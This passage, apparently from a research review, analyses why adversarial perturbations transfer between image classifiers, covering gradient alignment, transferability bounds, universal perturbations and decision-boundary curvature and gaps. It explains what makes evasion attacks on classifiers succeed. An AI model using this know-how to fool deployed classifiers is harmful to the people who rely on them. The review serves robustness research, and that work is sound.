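where $z$ is the sawtooth. The gradients are $(-z', 1)$ and $(z', 1)$. Since $z'$ is always 1 or −1 away from the corners, their inner product $1 - z'^2$ is zero, and the two networks have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere.

For a step along $-g_A$ from height 1, the flat test predicts that A fails after a length of about 0.7 and that B never fails. The test is wrong about both networks, because the path descends at 45° and crosses both boundaries between lengths of 1.40 and 1.43. The teeth barely affect where it crosses. A drawing in *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that share few weaknesses, makes the same point about boundaries that are close together but perpendicular.

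Gradients in real networks can turn quickly. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added random noise of at most 1/255 per pixel, a sixteenth of the usual attack limit, to 200 ImageNet photographs and compared each network's gradient before and after. The average cosine between the two gradients was 0.64 for ResNet-50, a turn of about 50°. It was 0.90 for the transformer ViT-B/16 and 0.36 for Swin-B, another transformer. For two ResNet-50s that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, it was 0.98. The gradient at the clean photograph is therefore a fair guide to an adversarially trained network but a poor one to an ordinary ResNet-50.

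### Testing the prediction on simple classifiers

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the first-order argument in terms of the loss. A step of length $\epsilon$ along the source's loss gradient raises the target's loss by about

$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon\, \|\nabla_x \ell_B\|\, R,$$

where $R$ is the cosine between the two loss gradients. A step along the target's own gradient would raise it by $\epsilon\|\nabla_x \ell_B\|$. So $R$ is the fraction of the best possible increase that an attacker keeps by working on the wrong network.

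They propose three quantities for predicting transfer: the gradient alignment $R$, the size $S$ of the target's gradient, and $V$, which measures how much the source's loss at the attacked point varies when one retrains the source on fresh samples of the same data. $V$ does not come from the formula. They reason that if the loss changes a lot from one training sample to the next, the search will climb a peak that the target doesn't have.

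A large $S$ need not mean that the boundary is near, because multiplying a linear classifier's score by ten makes its gradient ten times larger without moving its boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare $S$ only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their digit experiment, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool. The distance $d_B$ doesn't have this problem, because scaling the score multiplies the numerator and denominator of $d_B$ by the same factor.

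Demontis and colleagues tested evasion on the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST and the Android apps in DREBIN. They trained six kinds of classifier, each with weak and with strong regularisation, which is a penalty that keeps a model simple. For the digits, they trained the source and target classifiers on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated everything ten times. Random forests served only as targets because they have no gradient.

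For each pair of models, they compared the average $R$ with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack. The correlation was 0.91 for digits with steps of length 1, and 0.69 for apps with up to five changed features. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between $R$ and the similarity of the two perturbations, but this is to be expected for nearly linear classifiers, where the perturbation is almost the same as the gradient. Six of the ten source models were exactly linear, which favoured a linear test. The correlations also describe averages over many inputs, and a measure can rank pairs of models well without predicting which individual perturbations will transfer.

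Random forests have no gradient to compare. Demontis and colleagues perturbed digits by a length of 1, and about half of the perturbed digits fooled the forests, whichever source model they used. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A threshold so close to one end of the range is easy to cross by accident. The forests were fooled much less often on DREBIN, where the attack changed only a few features.

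### Simple sources and complex ones

The same experiments found that strongly regularised models made better sources. For steps of length 2, the average error across all the targets was as follows:

| Source model | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 57% | 68% |
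| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

Whether a perturbation that fools one model also fools another depends largely on how closely their gradients align. For two weakly regularised linear support vector machines trained on different samples of digits, the average cosine between the gradients was 0.14, compared with 0.88 under strong regularisation. The gradient of a linear classifier is its weight vector, so the weakly regularised models had fitted different chance patterns in their training samples, and a perturbation that exploits one model's patterns has little effect on the other.

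Adversarial training is a rough counterpart for deep networks, since it also makes the gradient change more slowly. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 architectures this way. They then took four of them, in both ordinary and adversarially trained versions, and tested their perturbations on larger networks. With an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, perturbations from ordinary sources left ordinary targets with 32.9% accuracy, and those from adversarially trained sources left them with 26.6%. The gap was much wider for adversarially trained targets, which had 48.1% accuracy against perturbations from ordinary sources and 13.2% against those from adversarially trained sources.

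That wider gap fits the gradient account. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on defended networks, reports from 1,000 ImageNet photographs that robust targets have gradients closer to those of robust sources than to those of ordinary ones, even across very different architectures. The usual cosine may still be a crude measure for robust networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) notes that their gradients are close to zero for most pixels, whereas the cosine treats all pixels as active contributors.

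Adversarial training with larger perturbations does not always make a network a better source of attacks on other networks. Jiang and Chen attacked a series of ResNet-50s that differed only in the size of the perturbations used in training, then tested the resulting perturbations on Swin-B. Those from the ordinary network succeeded on 41.2% of images. Training with perturbations of 0.5/255 raised this to 88.4%, but training with 8/255 raised it only to 44.4%. If smoothness alone determined how good a source is, the rate should have kept rising, or at least not fallen by half.

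### Guarantees for curved boundaries

*TRS* uses gradient similarity and smoothness to bound the probability of transfer. It calls a network $\beta$-smooth if moving the input by a distance $r$ changes the loss gradient by at most $\beta r$, so a smaller $\beta$ means a smoother network. A ReLU network whose gradient jumps has no finite $\beta$, so strictly speaking, the bounds don't apply to it.

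For an attack that aims at a chosen label with a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$, *TRS* proves that

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \leq \frac{\xi_A + \xi_B}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon G\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

whenever the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the networks' average losses on clean inputs, $G$ is an upper limit on the size of their gradients, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network assigns to the chosen label on any clean input. $\overline{S}$ is the largest cosine between their gradients at any input. The proof expands both losses around the clean input and uses the fact that one step can't align well with two dissimilar gradients.

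The bound falls as the gradients become less similar and as the networks become smoother, but the similarity term has limited influence. With average losses of 0.05, $\ell_{\min} = 4$, $G = 1$ and $\beta = 0.03$, the bound for a step of length 1 is 5.1% when the gradients are identical and 4.4% when they are perpendicular, so it is low mainly because the step is short. For a step of length 1.8, the figures are 33% and 12%. Since $\overline{S}$ is a maximum over all inputs, a single input where the gradients line up makes it 1. The low average cosine that experimenters report therefore can't be used as $\overline{S}$ in the theorem.

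There is also a lower bound. For an attack that always fools A, it reads

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \geq 1 - \eta_A - \eta_B - \frac{\epsilon + c_A}{\epsilon + c_B} - \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + c_B}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline{S}},$$

where $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the error rates on clean inputs and $\underline{S}$ is the smallest cosine between the gradients at any input. The constants $c_A$ and $c_B$ combine the fall in loss during the attack, the size of the gradient and $\beta$. The last term shrinks as the gradients become more similar, so the guarantee improves.

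However, the bound's value can be too low to be useful. Suppose that A and B are the same network, so every perturbation that fools one fools the other. The last term is then zero. But $c_A$ is a maximum over inputs and $c_B$ is a minimum of almost the same expression, so $c_A$ is at least $c_B$. As long as $\epsilon + c_B$ is positive, the fraction before the last term is at least 1, so the bound is at most zero and guarantees nothing even in this easiest case. The bound is useful only if the target's boundary is closer than the source's by a wide margin at every input.

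### Making gradients perpendicular on purpose

If dissimilar gradients were enough to prevent transfer, one could prevent it by training models to have them. *Reducing Adversarial Example* (2019) added a training penalty on the similarity of two models' gradients and reported that a perturbation that fools one model then fails on the other.

*TRS* tested how far this goes. One group of networks had only a penalty on the absolute cosine between their gradients. Another group, trained with the full method, also had a penalty on the largest gradient anywhere within a small distance of each training image, which encourages smoothness. The attacks below target each group as a whole on CIFAR-10, with full access to its weights:

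| Attack on the group | Accuracy, cosine penalty only | Accuracy, full method |
|---|---|---|
| One step, ℓ∞ limit 0.02 | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| Fifty steps, ℓ∞ limit 0.01 | 0.0% | 50.5% |

The networks with only the cosine penalty did better against a single step along the gradient at the clean image, but failed completely against a smaller perturbation built up over fifty steps. The sawtooth pair would behave the same way. The penalty had made the gradients perpendicular at the images themselves, and the attack succeeded by moving a short distance away and recomputing the gradient. The comparison isn't a clean test of transfer, though, because a penalty on large gradients also makes each network harder to fool individually, which would raise the group's accuracy even if the networks shared all their weaknesses.

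### Does a smoother target resist transfer?

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) rewrite the upper bound on transferability from *TRS* with separate smoothness terms for the source and target, and conclude that a less smooth target lowers the bound. But in their printed formula, a less smooth target by itself makes the denominator smaller, which raises the bound. Their conclusion holds only if the gradients also become less similar, by enough to outweigh this effect.

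Their measurements do support the conclusion for the networks they trained. They varied the learning rate of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, since lower rates tend to produce less smooth networks, and attacked it with perturbations computed jointly on ten other networks, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. At a learning rate of 0.1, the target misclassified every perturbed image. At 0.0001, it classified 48% correctly, though its accuracy on clean images had dropped from 95% to 83%. Against an attacker who could query the target and use its outputs to adjust the perturbation, the same reduction in learning rate lowered accuracy from 26% to 13%.

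Demontis and colleagues had found that complex targets were more vulnerable to transferred perturbations. When the source was a strongly regularised linear support vector machine and the steps had length 2, a weakly regularised neural network got 68% of the digits wrong and a strongly regularised one got 59% wrong. The condition $\epsilon\cos\theta > d_B$ is consistent with both this result and Zimmer and Karame's. A less smooth target tends to have a nearer boundary, which makes the attack easier, but its gradients also tend to agree less with the source's, which makes the attack harder. The nearer boundary seems to have mattered more on the digits, and the poorer agreement seems to have mattered more in Zimmer and Karame's networks. Neither group measured both quantities in a way that would confirm this.

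### Predicting individual images

All of these comparisons are between averages. Jiang and Chen asked whether alignment can identify particular images. They studied a common addition to transfer attacks, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. This changes the attack's outcome for some photographs but not others, and also changes how well the source's and target's gradients agree in sign.

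The change in agreement measured at the clean photograph had no significant association with which outcomes changed in any of eight source–target pairs, and the median correlation was 0.02. When Jiang and Chen instead averaged the agreement over all ten steps of the attack, the association was significant in all eight pairs, with a median correlation of 0.22. The best predictor was a running total of how far the target was from making an error. It had a correlation of 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Computing that total requires running the target on every intermediate image, and by then one could check directly whether the last image fools it.

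## How well does a perturbation made for one image fool the same network on others?

A perturbation computed for one photograph is much less likely to fool the same network on other photographs than one built for many photographs together. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that both kinds would carry over. Perturbations in some directions fool a network on most images, but an attack on a single image doesn't usually find those directions.

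### Building one perturbation from many images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single vector $v$ that changes a network's label on most natural images. Their algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and takes a set of images one at a time. If adding $v$ to an image $x_i$ doesn't already change its label, the algorithm finds the shortest extra step that carries $x_i + v$ across the decision boundary, and adds that step to $v$. Whenever $v$ exceeds the size limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit. A step added for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one, so the algorithm goes through the set repeatedly until $v$ fools the network on the desired share of the images.

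In "Universal adversarial perturbations" (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one perturbation for each of six networks, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs, about ten from each of 1,000 classes. They then tested each perturbation on the same network with 50,000 other photographs. They counted a network as fooled when the perturbation changed its label for a photograph, whether or not the original label was correct. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the perturbations fooled the networks on between 78% and 94% of the new photographs. The rate was 93.3% for CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and 84.0% for the much deeper ResNet-152.

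The method doesn't need many images. A perturbation built from 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new ones. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) describes a different construction that reached a fooling rate of 56% using 16 images.

### Reusing a perturbation made for one image

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this directly on CaffeNet. They computed perturbations for one randomly chosen photograph, stretched them to a Euclidean length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image, and added them to all the other photographs. At the same length, the universal perturbation fooled 85% of the test photographs and a random vector fooled 10%. The perturbations made for one photograph did much worse than the universal one, but the paper gives their rates only as curves on a graph.

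Based on figures in the paper, the nearest boundary is only about 50 away from a typical photograph. The reused perturbations were therefore stretched to around forty times the length needed to fool the network on the images they were made for, so being too short can't be the reason they failed on others.

In a classifier with one linear score $\langle w_k, x\rangle + b_k$ per label, a given step changes each score by the same amount for every image. Unless two labels tie, a long enough step along $v$ therefore gives every image the label with the largest $\langle w_k, v\rangle$, which changes the label of every image that didn't already have it. With 1,000 equally common labels, a long enough step in almost any direction would fool the classifier on 99.9% of images. Universal perturbations are therefore not surprising in themselves, but it is puzzling that they are so short, and that a perturbation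 of the same length made for one image fools the network on far fewer other images.

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) gave VGG-19 an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the two added together, and compared the class scores. With a universal perturbation, the scores for the sum correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation than with those for the image. With a perturbation made for that image, the scores for the sum still resembled those for the image, and the perturbation alone looked much like noise. They conclude that a universal perturbation contains a recognisable pattern on its own, whereas a single-image perturbation forms one only in combination with its image.

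This fits the poor results of reused perturbations. The correlation also has some value as a measure. In a check on 445 pairs of photographs where the network gave the sum the label of one member, the correlation identified that member 96% of the time. But the main comparison rests on one photograph, with further examples in a supplement, and a correlation between scores doesn't explain what in the network makes the combination work.

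### Some classes escape

Universal perturbations tend to push images towards a few labels. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received, the classes fell into separate groups, and most arrows in a group led to a single label. They suggest that these dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. The linear classifier similarly has one dominant label.

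We would then expect images that already belong to a dominant class to keep their label. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found something like this on CIFAR-10. One perturbation with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, lowering it on every class except birds. If the network still recognised nearly all the birds, its accuracy on the other nine classes averaged about 12%. The perturbation probably pushed images from those classes towards the label "bird", though the paper doesn't report this.

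Computing a separate perturbation for each class reduced accuracy on every class to around 10% or less. So the network is not especially hard to fool on birds, but fooling it there takes a perturbation in a different direction.

In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), Gupta, Sinha and colleagues found that fooling rates on ImageNet vary widely between classes. They removed the nonlinear steps from a trained network, which leaves a single linear map, and took one perturbation per class from its weights. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, these perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 46% of photographs on average, but the rate was below 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and above 80% for 37. The rates for individual classes on ResNet-18 differed from those on VGG-16 by only 11 percentage points on average, so much of the variation seems to come from the classes themselves.

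Their intermediate results also show how ignoring the individual image affects an attack. An attack on VGG-16 that used the gradient at each photograph, and pushed the score for its class below the average of the others, succeeded on 96.2% of photographs. Replacing that gradient with the fixed direction from the linear map reduced the rate to 46%. On MNIST, the same change raised the rate slightly, from 81.5% to 87.5%, which suggests that a single direction per class describes a small digit classifier much better than it describes VGG-16. The linear map is a crude approximation, though, and a better choice of fixed direction would have reduced the success rate less on ImageNet.

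### Boundaries that face similar ways

The first geometric explanation of universal perturbations treats the boundary as flat near each image, with an orientation that can vary from image to image. The shortest perturbation for an image is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses, so it gives the boundary's normal there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these normals for many photographs and found that, on CaffeNet, they lay largely in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random vector of length 2,000 from the 100 main dimensions of that subspace fooled the network on 38% of new photographs, compared with 10% for an unrestricted random vector.

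Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose every image is at distance 1 from its nearest boundary, and all the normals lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. If the flat model holds out to a large enough distance, there is one vector $v$ of length at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

such that $v$ or $-v$ changes the label on at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images. The proof picks $v$ at random from the subspace. Its component along any given normal is typically its length divided by $\sqrt m$, so a vector of the stated length reaches the boundary with probability at least $1-\delta$. If random vectors succeed that often on average, at least one of them must do so.

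By the same reasoning, a random direction in the full image space needs a length of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. The theorem's perturbation is therefore much shorter when $m$ is much smaller than $d$. For deep networks, however, $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the guaranteed length too large to explain the perturbations that attackers find. Under the theorem, the attacker can also choose between $v$ and $-v$ for each image, whereas a universal perturbation has to be the same for every image.

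### Boundaries that bend towards the images

The second model in the 2017 analysis allows for curvature, again positive where the boundary bends towards the image. For example, if an image lies inside a disc of radius 50, at distance 1 from the nearest point of the edge, a step at right angles to the shortest route out leaves the disc after a distance of $\sqrt{50^2 - 49^2}$, or about 9.9. If the edge were a straight line, the step would run parallel to it and never cross it. A step in the opposite direction also leaves the disc after about 9.9, so the sign of the step doesn't matter.

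The theorem assumes that many images have boundaries of this kind along the same directions. Take a subspace of $m$ dimensions and, for each image, a plane that contains the image's normal and a direction $v$ from the subspace. Within that plane, the part of the image's own decision region that lies nearby must fit inside a disc that touches the boundary at its nearest point. The quantity $\kappa$ sets how tight the disc is, and a larger $\kappa$ means a smaller disc. If this holds for all but a fraction $\beta$ of the directions in the subspace, for almost every image, then some single vector of length at most

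$$\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}$$

changes the label on at least a fraction $1 - \delta - \beta$ of images. In words, if the boundary bends strongly towards most images along shared directions, one short perturbation fools the network on most of them.

The formulas in the proof give the disc a radius of $1/(2\kappa)$, so the disc in the example has $\kappa = 0.01$, and the term $1/\sqrt\kappa$ is 10, almost equal to the sideways distance. A drawing in the paper instead gives the radius as $1/\kappa$, and the printed definition of the model reverses an inequality that is correct in the proof. The other term covers vectors that point slightly away from an image's nearest boundary. It shrinks as $m$ grows, because a random vector in many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given normal.

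With $\kappa = 0.01$, $m = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 34 times the distance to the nearest boundary, and with $\kappa = 0.1$ it is less than 6 times. For the same $m$ and $\delta$, the flat theorem gives a bound of 165 times that distance. These are all upper limits, so we can't tell from them which model describes a real network.

An experiment by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and measured the boundary's second derivatives near 100 images. They averaged these measurements and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. When the subspace spanned by these directions had few dimensions, the boundary also bent towards validation images along most directions in it. Random vectors from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 85% of the validation images, and were a fifth as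 long as unrestricted random noise must be to fool it on most of them. The earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 images to do as well. Random vectors from the subspace of normals fooled the network on far fewer than 85% of the images.

This result is hard to explain with one flat boundary per image, because $v$ and $-v$ couldn't then both fool the network on the same image. Random vectors would therefore succeed on at most half of the images on average. The 38% for CaffeNet is compatible with this limit, but the 85% for LeNet isn't. Several flat boundaries around one region could also exceed the limit, but plots showed the boundary bending sharply towards the images along universal perturbations, which the original algorithm had found without using curvature. The boundary was nearly flat along random directions.

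### Directions that belong to a class

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, extended this theory by measuring curvature for one class at a time. For the class "frog", for example, they took images of other things, moved each to its boundary with "frog", and averaged the second derivatives there. If the curvature along a direction is positive, the frog boundary bends towards the images outside the class, so steps either way along that direction should make the network classify other images as frogs. If it is negative, the boundary bends towards the frogs, so steps should make the network classify frogs as something else. Steps along flat directions should not change the classification.

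All three predictions held on the networks tested. One network trained on CIFAR-10 classified an image of a deer as a frog when a faint pattern of diamond stripes was added, and also when the pattern was subtracted. As the amount of the pattern changed, the frog score followed a curve of nearly the same shape for most images, shifted up or down. The score was roughly the sum of a function of the image's component along the pattern and a function of everything else in the image. Where this holds, the effect of a step along the pattern barely depends on the starting image, as transfer between points requires.

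The same directions also carry much of the networks' accuracy. Jetley and colleagues kept only the components of the test images that lay along the most curved directions for each class. A relatively small number of these directions was often enough to recover most of the original accuracy, while the same number of flat directions recovered far less. The 2017 analysis had recommended suppressing the shared curved directions to make networks robust. Jetley and colleagues replied that any robustness gained this way must reduce accuracy, because the network uses those directions to classify ordinary images.

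Later results support the connection but suggest that the price can be small. Benz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in four ways and attacked each version with its own universal perturbation:

| Images used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.9% | 20.9% |
| Images with individual perturbations | 83.8% | 82.6% |
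| Images with one shared perturbation | 93.7% | 88.5% |
| Images with one perturbation per class | 93.6% | 93.0% |

The last network lost little more than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images and became almost immune to universal perturbations. The table doesn't test perturbations made for individual images, so the network may not be robust to those. The result still counts against a strong reading of Jetley and colleagues' claim, since training can change how a network uses a direction without discarding the information in it.

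This works only if the perturbations keep changing during training. In an earlier attempt, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained a network on images with ten fixed universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of photographs, down from 93.7%, and further rounds brought no improvement. A possible reason is that the curved subspace contains many different universal perturbations, so a network that resists ten of them can still be vulnerable to the rest.

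### The boundary around a single image

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary around one image at a time. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that fools the network, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50.

The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a step of length 0.25 fooled the network on 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and on 89 along the tenth. On an adversarially trained version, even a step of length 1 fooled the network on only 60 images along the first direction and 19 along the tenth. Along random directions sampled between the 50 axes, the distance usually changed smoothly too, with occasional gaps where the boundary lay much farther away. The region where a network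 fails is therefore broad, and an attacker can reach it from any one image along many perpendicular directions.

Each of these subspaces belongs to a single image, whereas the subspaces in the curvature theory are shared by many. Two images that each have 50 good directions are unlikely to share any by chance. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a vector from one random 50-dimensional subspace has, on average, only 1.6% of its squared length inside another. The success of universal perturbations must come from some regularity in the network or the data, which measurements around separate images can't reveal.

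Their curvature measurements seem at first to contradict the theory. They measured ten boundary points for each of 50 of the images and found both positive and negative curvature at every point, using the same sign convention as the 2017 analysis. For ordinarily trained networks the mean tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bent away from the image. The boundary was flatter after adversarial training.

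But the theory doesn't involve the mean. At any point, the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions along it. Suppose 20 of them are 0.5 and the other 3,051 are −0.01. The mean is then about −0.007, although the boundary bends strongly towards the image along 20 directions. If those 20 directions were the same at most images, the curved theorem could still guarantee a short universal perturbation. The mean may also tend to be negative at the boundary point nearest an image, because positive curvature there can't exceed one divided by its distance from the image, or another boundary point would be nearer, while negative curvature has no such limit.

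The negative mean also persisted when Paiton and colleagues looked only within the subspaces they had found. This rules out the possibility that the boundary bends towards an image along all the directions where it is close. The shared directions remain untested, because they did not choose these subspaces for what they have in common across images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), shows slices through the boundary near one image that look sharply curved or almost flat depending on the directions that define the slice. Measuring curvature along known universal perturbations with the newer method would be a decisive test of the shared directions.

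Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, and they test two of them on spheres, where the right answer is known. Their objection is less damaging to the 2017 results than it sounds. For one formula, the average error on a sphere of radius 1 is 0.5 in two dimensions, 0.2 in five and 0.1 in ten. These are exactly the errors the formula would produce if it got every curvature along the surface right but added a spurious zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface. The other formula, from a 2019 thesis, omits a normalisation and has much larger errors. The 2017 analysis describes a proper projection onto the surface, which gives the correct sign for the curvature along a given direction.

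The finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary seems to conflict more directly with an older result. Gupta and colleagues collected boundary points between pairs of MNIST digits and tried to fit a flat surface through each set. The fit was good (an $R^2$ of at least 0.9) for 38 of 81 boundaries in an ordinary network and for none in an adversarially trained one. Both results can be true because curvature describes the boundary close to one point, while the fit tests whether points found from many images lie on one flat surface. The strip network's boundary would fail that test even though both of its walls are straight.

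The same experiments suggest that adversarial training makes adversarial directions less widely shared across images. In the ordinary network, most single-image perturbations lay close to a small subspace, and a random vector from its five main dimensions fooled the network on 36% of digits. In the adversarially trained network, the perturbations spread over many more dimensions, and the same procedure fooled it on 1.7%. The low rate is partly due to the greater distance to the boundary, which protects the network from any perturbation of limited size. That distance is a weaker explanation for the wider spread, which depends on the perturbations' directions rather than their lengths.

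## How close are the boundaries of separately trained networks?

Along a direction that fools one network, the gap between its boundary and that of a second network trained for the same task is often smaller than the distance from the input to the first boundary. In that case, a perturbation that goes well past the first boundary also crosses the second. The gap varies a lot between pairs of networks.

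### The gap between two boundaries

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected network on MNIST and DREBIN. From each test example they moved along a straight line in steps of 0.05 until the first classifier changed its label, then did the same for the second classifier on the same line. They repeated this along three lines per example, one in an adversarial direction for the first classifier, one toward the nearest test example of another class, and one toward a random point that the first classifier put in another class.

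Along all three lines, the gap between the two classifiers' boundaries was smaller for most pairs than the distance from the image to the first boundary. For example, when logistic regression was the first classifier, its boundary was about 4 from the image in the direction of the nearest image of another class, and the average gap to the other classifiers' boundaries was below 1.

For two fully connected networks, the source's boundary was 1.64 away on average along the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. If the target's boundary is the farther one, a step of 1.7 fools only the source, and fooling both takes a step of about 1.96. The attack used steps of length 5, which go so far past the source's boundary that a gap of 0.32 hardly matters.

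We can't infer what happens on a particular image by adding two averages, though. A step of 5 is also large for MNIST, since it changes each of the 784 pixels by 18% of the brightness range when spread evenly.

When the target had undergone adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, so a step of about 2.27 would still be enough on average. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training leaves the boundary roughly where it was and mainly degrades the gradients that an attacker would use. This conclusion may have been true of the methods of 2017, but it doesn't fit newer ones. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary much farther away in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than in an ordinary one.

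### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr and colleagues also counted the directions in which a step fools both networks. They looked for perturbations at right angles to one another, each of length at most $\epsilon = 5$, that all raise the source's loss by at least some amount $\gamma$. If the loss is linear with gradient $g$, a step of length $\epsilon$ does this when the cosine of its angle with $g$ is at least

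$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}.$$

(The preprint prints the inverse of this fraction.) In $d$ dimensions, the largest possible number of such directions is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right).$$

To see why, take $k$ perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of their cosines with $g$ add up to at most 1, so if every cosine is at least $\alpha$, then $k\alpha^2 \leq 1$. To reach this bound, take $k$ perpendicular axes and the diagonal that makes the same angle with all of them. The diagonal's cosine with each axis is $1/\sqrt k$, so rotating the axes and diagonal together until the diagonal points along $g$ gives $k$ suitable directions. Since $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to $\epsilon$, doubling the step length quadruples the count, up to a maximum of $d$.

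The MNIST results, averaged over images, were as follows:

| Source and target | Directions that fool the source | Of these, directions that fool the target | Transfer rate with one direction per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 44.28 | 24.87 | 94% |
| Convolutional networks | 15.18 | 2.24 | 69% |

Forty-four perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at most about 0.15 with the gradient, so a step of length 5 in such a direction moves just 0.75 along the gradient. A flat boundary would have to be no more than 0.75 away for all 44 steps to cross it. The average distance for a closely related network was 1.64, which would allow only nine directions. Part of the discrepancy arises because the most vulnerable images had over 200 directions each, which raises the average number. A boundary that bends towards the image could account for the rest.

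Tramèr and colleagues call the count the dimension of the adversarial subspace, but it is safer to treat it as a measure of the width of a cone around the gradient, because the misclassified points near an image normally fill a region with as many dimensions as the image.

They also sampled random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the directions span. These fooled the fully connected source in 99% of cases and its target in 89%, and the convolutional source in 80% and its target in 63%. These high rates are less surprising if each perturbation mixes 44 such directions with random positive weights between 0 and 1, because the mixture then typically has a cosine of about 0.87 with the gradient and is nearly a gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues don't specify the weights, but with a flat boundary and weights of either sign, at most half of the mixtures could succeed.

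The single directions transfer less often, perhaps because they overshoot so little. When there are as many directions as a flat boundary allows, each step only just reaches the source network's boundary. A different search, confined to the linear piece of the ReLU network around each image, can find shorter perturbations, and 17% of them transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step.

### Nearly perpendicular gradients, similar boundaries

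Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks in 2016: three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They computed the cosine between the gradients of each pair of networks on each of 100 photographs. The averages ranged from 0.01 to 0.04 and were highest between ResNets.

Their plots of the boundaries seem inconsistent with this. The plots are on a plane through the anemone fish photograph, spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. In this plane, each of the five networks assigns the correct label within a closed patch around the photograph, and the outlines of the patches nearly coincide. All five patches are narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction, although that gradient is nearly perpendicular to the other four networks' gradients.

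The two findings can both be true because the perturbations are so large. In 150,528 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.003, so 0.02 is well above chance. CaffeNet's nearest boundary is about 50 away from a typical photograph, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.13 on the 0-to-255 scale. Liu and colleagues' untargeted perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 23, around 180 times as much. If their networks' boundaries are about as near as CaffeNet's, a perturbation of that size with a cosine of 0.02 to the direction of the nearest boundary would go about 3.5 times as far in that direction as it needs to. This calculation is rough because a boundary is unlikely to stay flat over such a distance, but it shows that a tiny cosine doesn't rule out transfer.

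It also predicts that short steps will fail to fool other networks. Perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 1.2 to 1.6 fooled every source network on every photograph, but fooled the other networks on only 0% to 16% of photographs. Random noise as large as the long perturbations left the networks with 67% to 86% accuracy, so size alone doesn't explain the long perturbations' success.

Overshooting doesn't always work either. On one photograph, as the step along VGG-16's gradient grew, ResNet-152's prediction went from wrong back to right twice before it stayed wrong.

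### Why the chosen label rarely transfers

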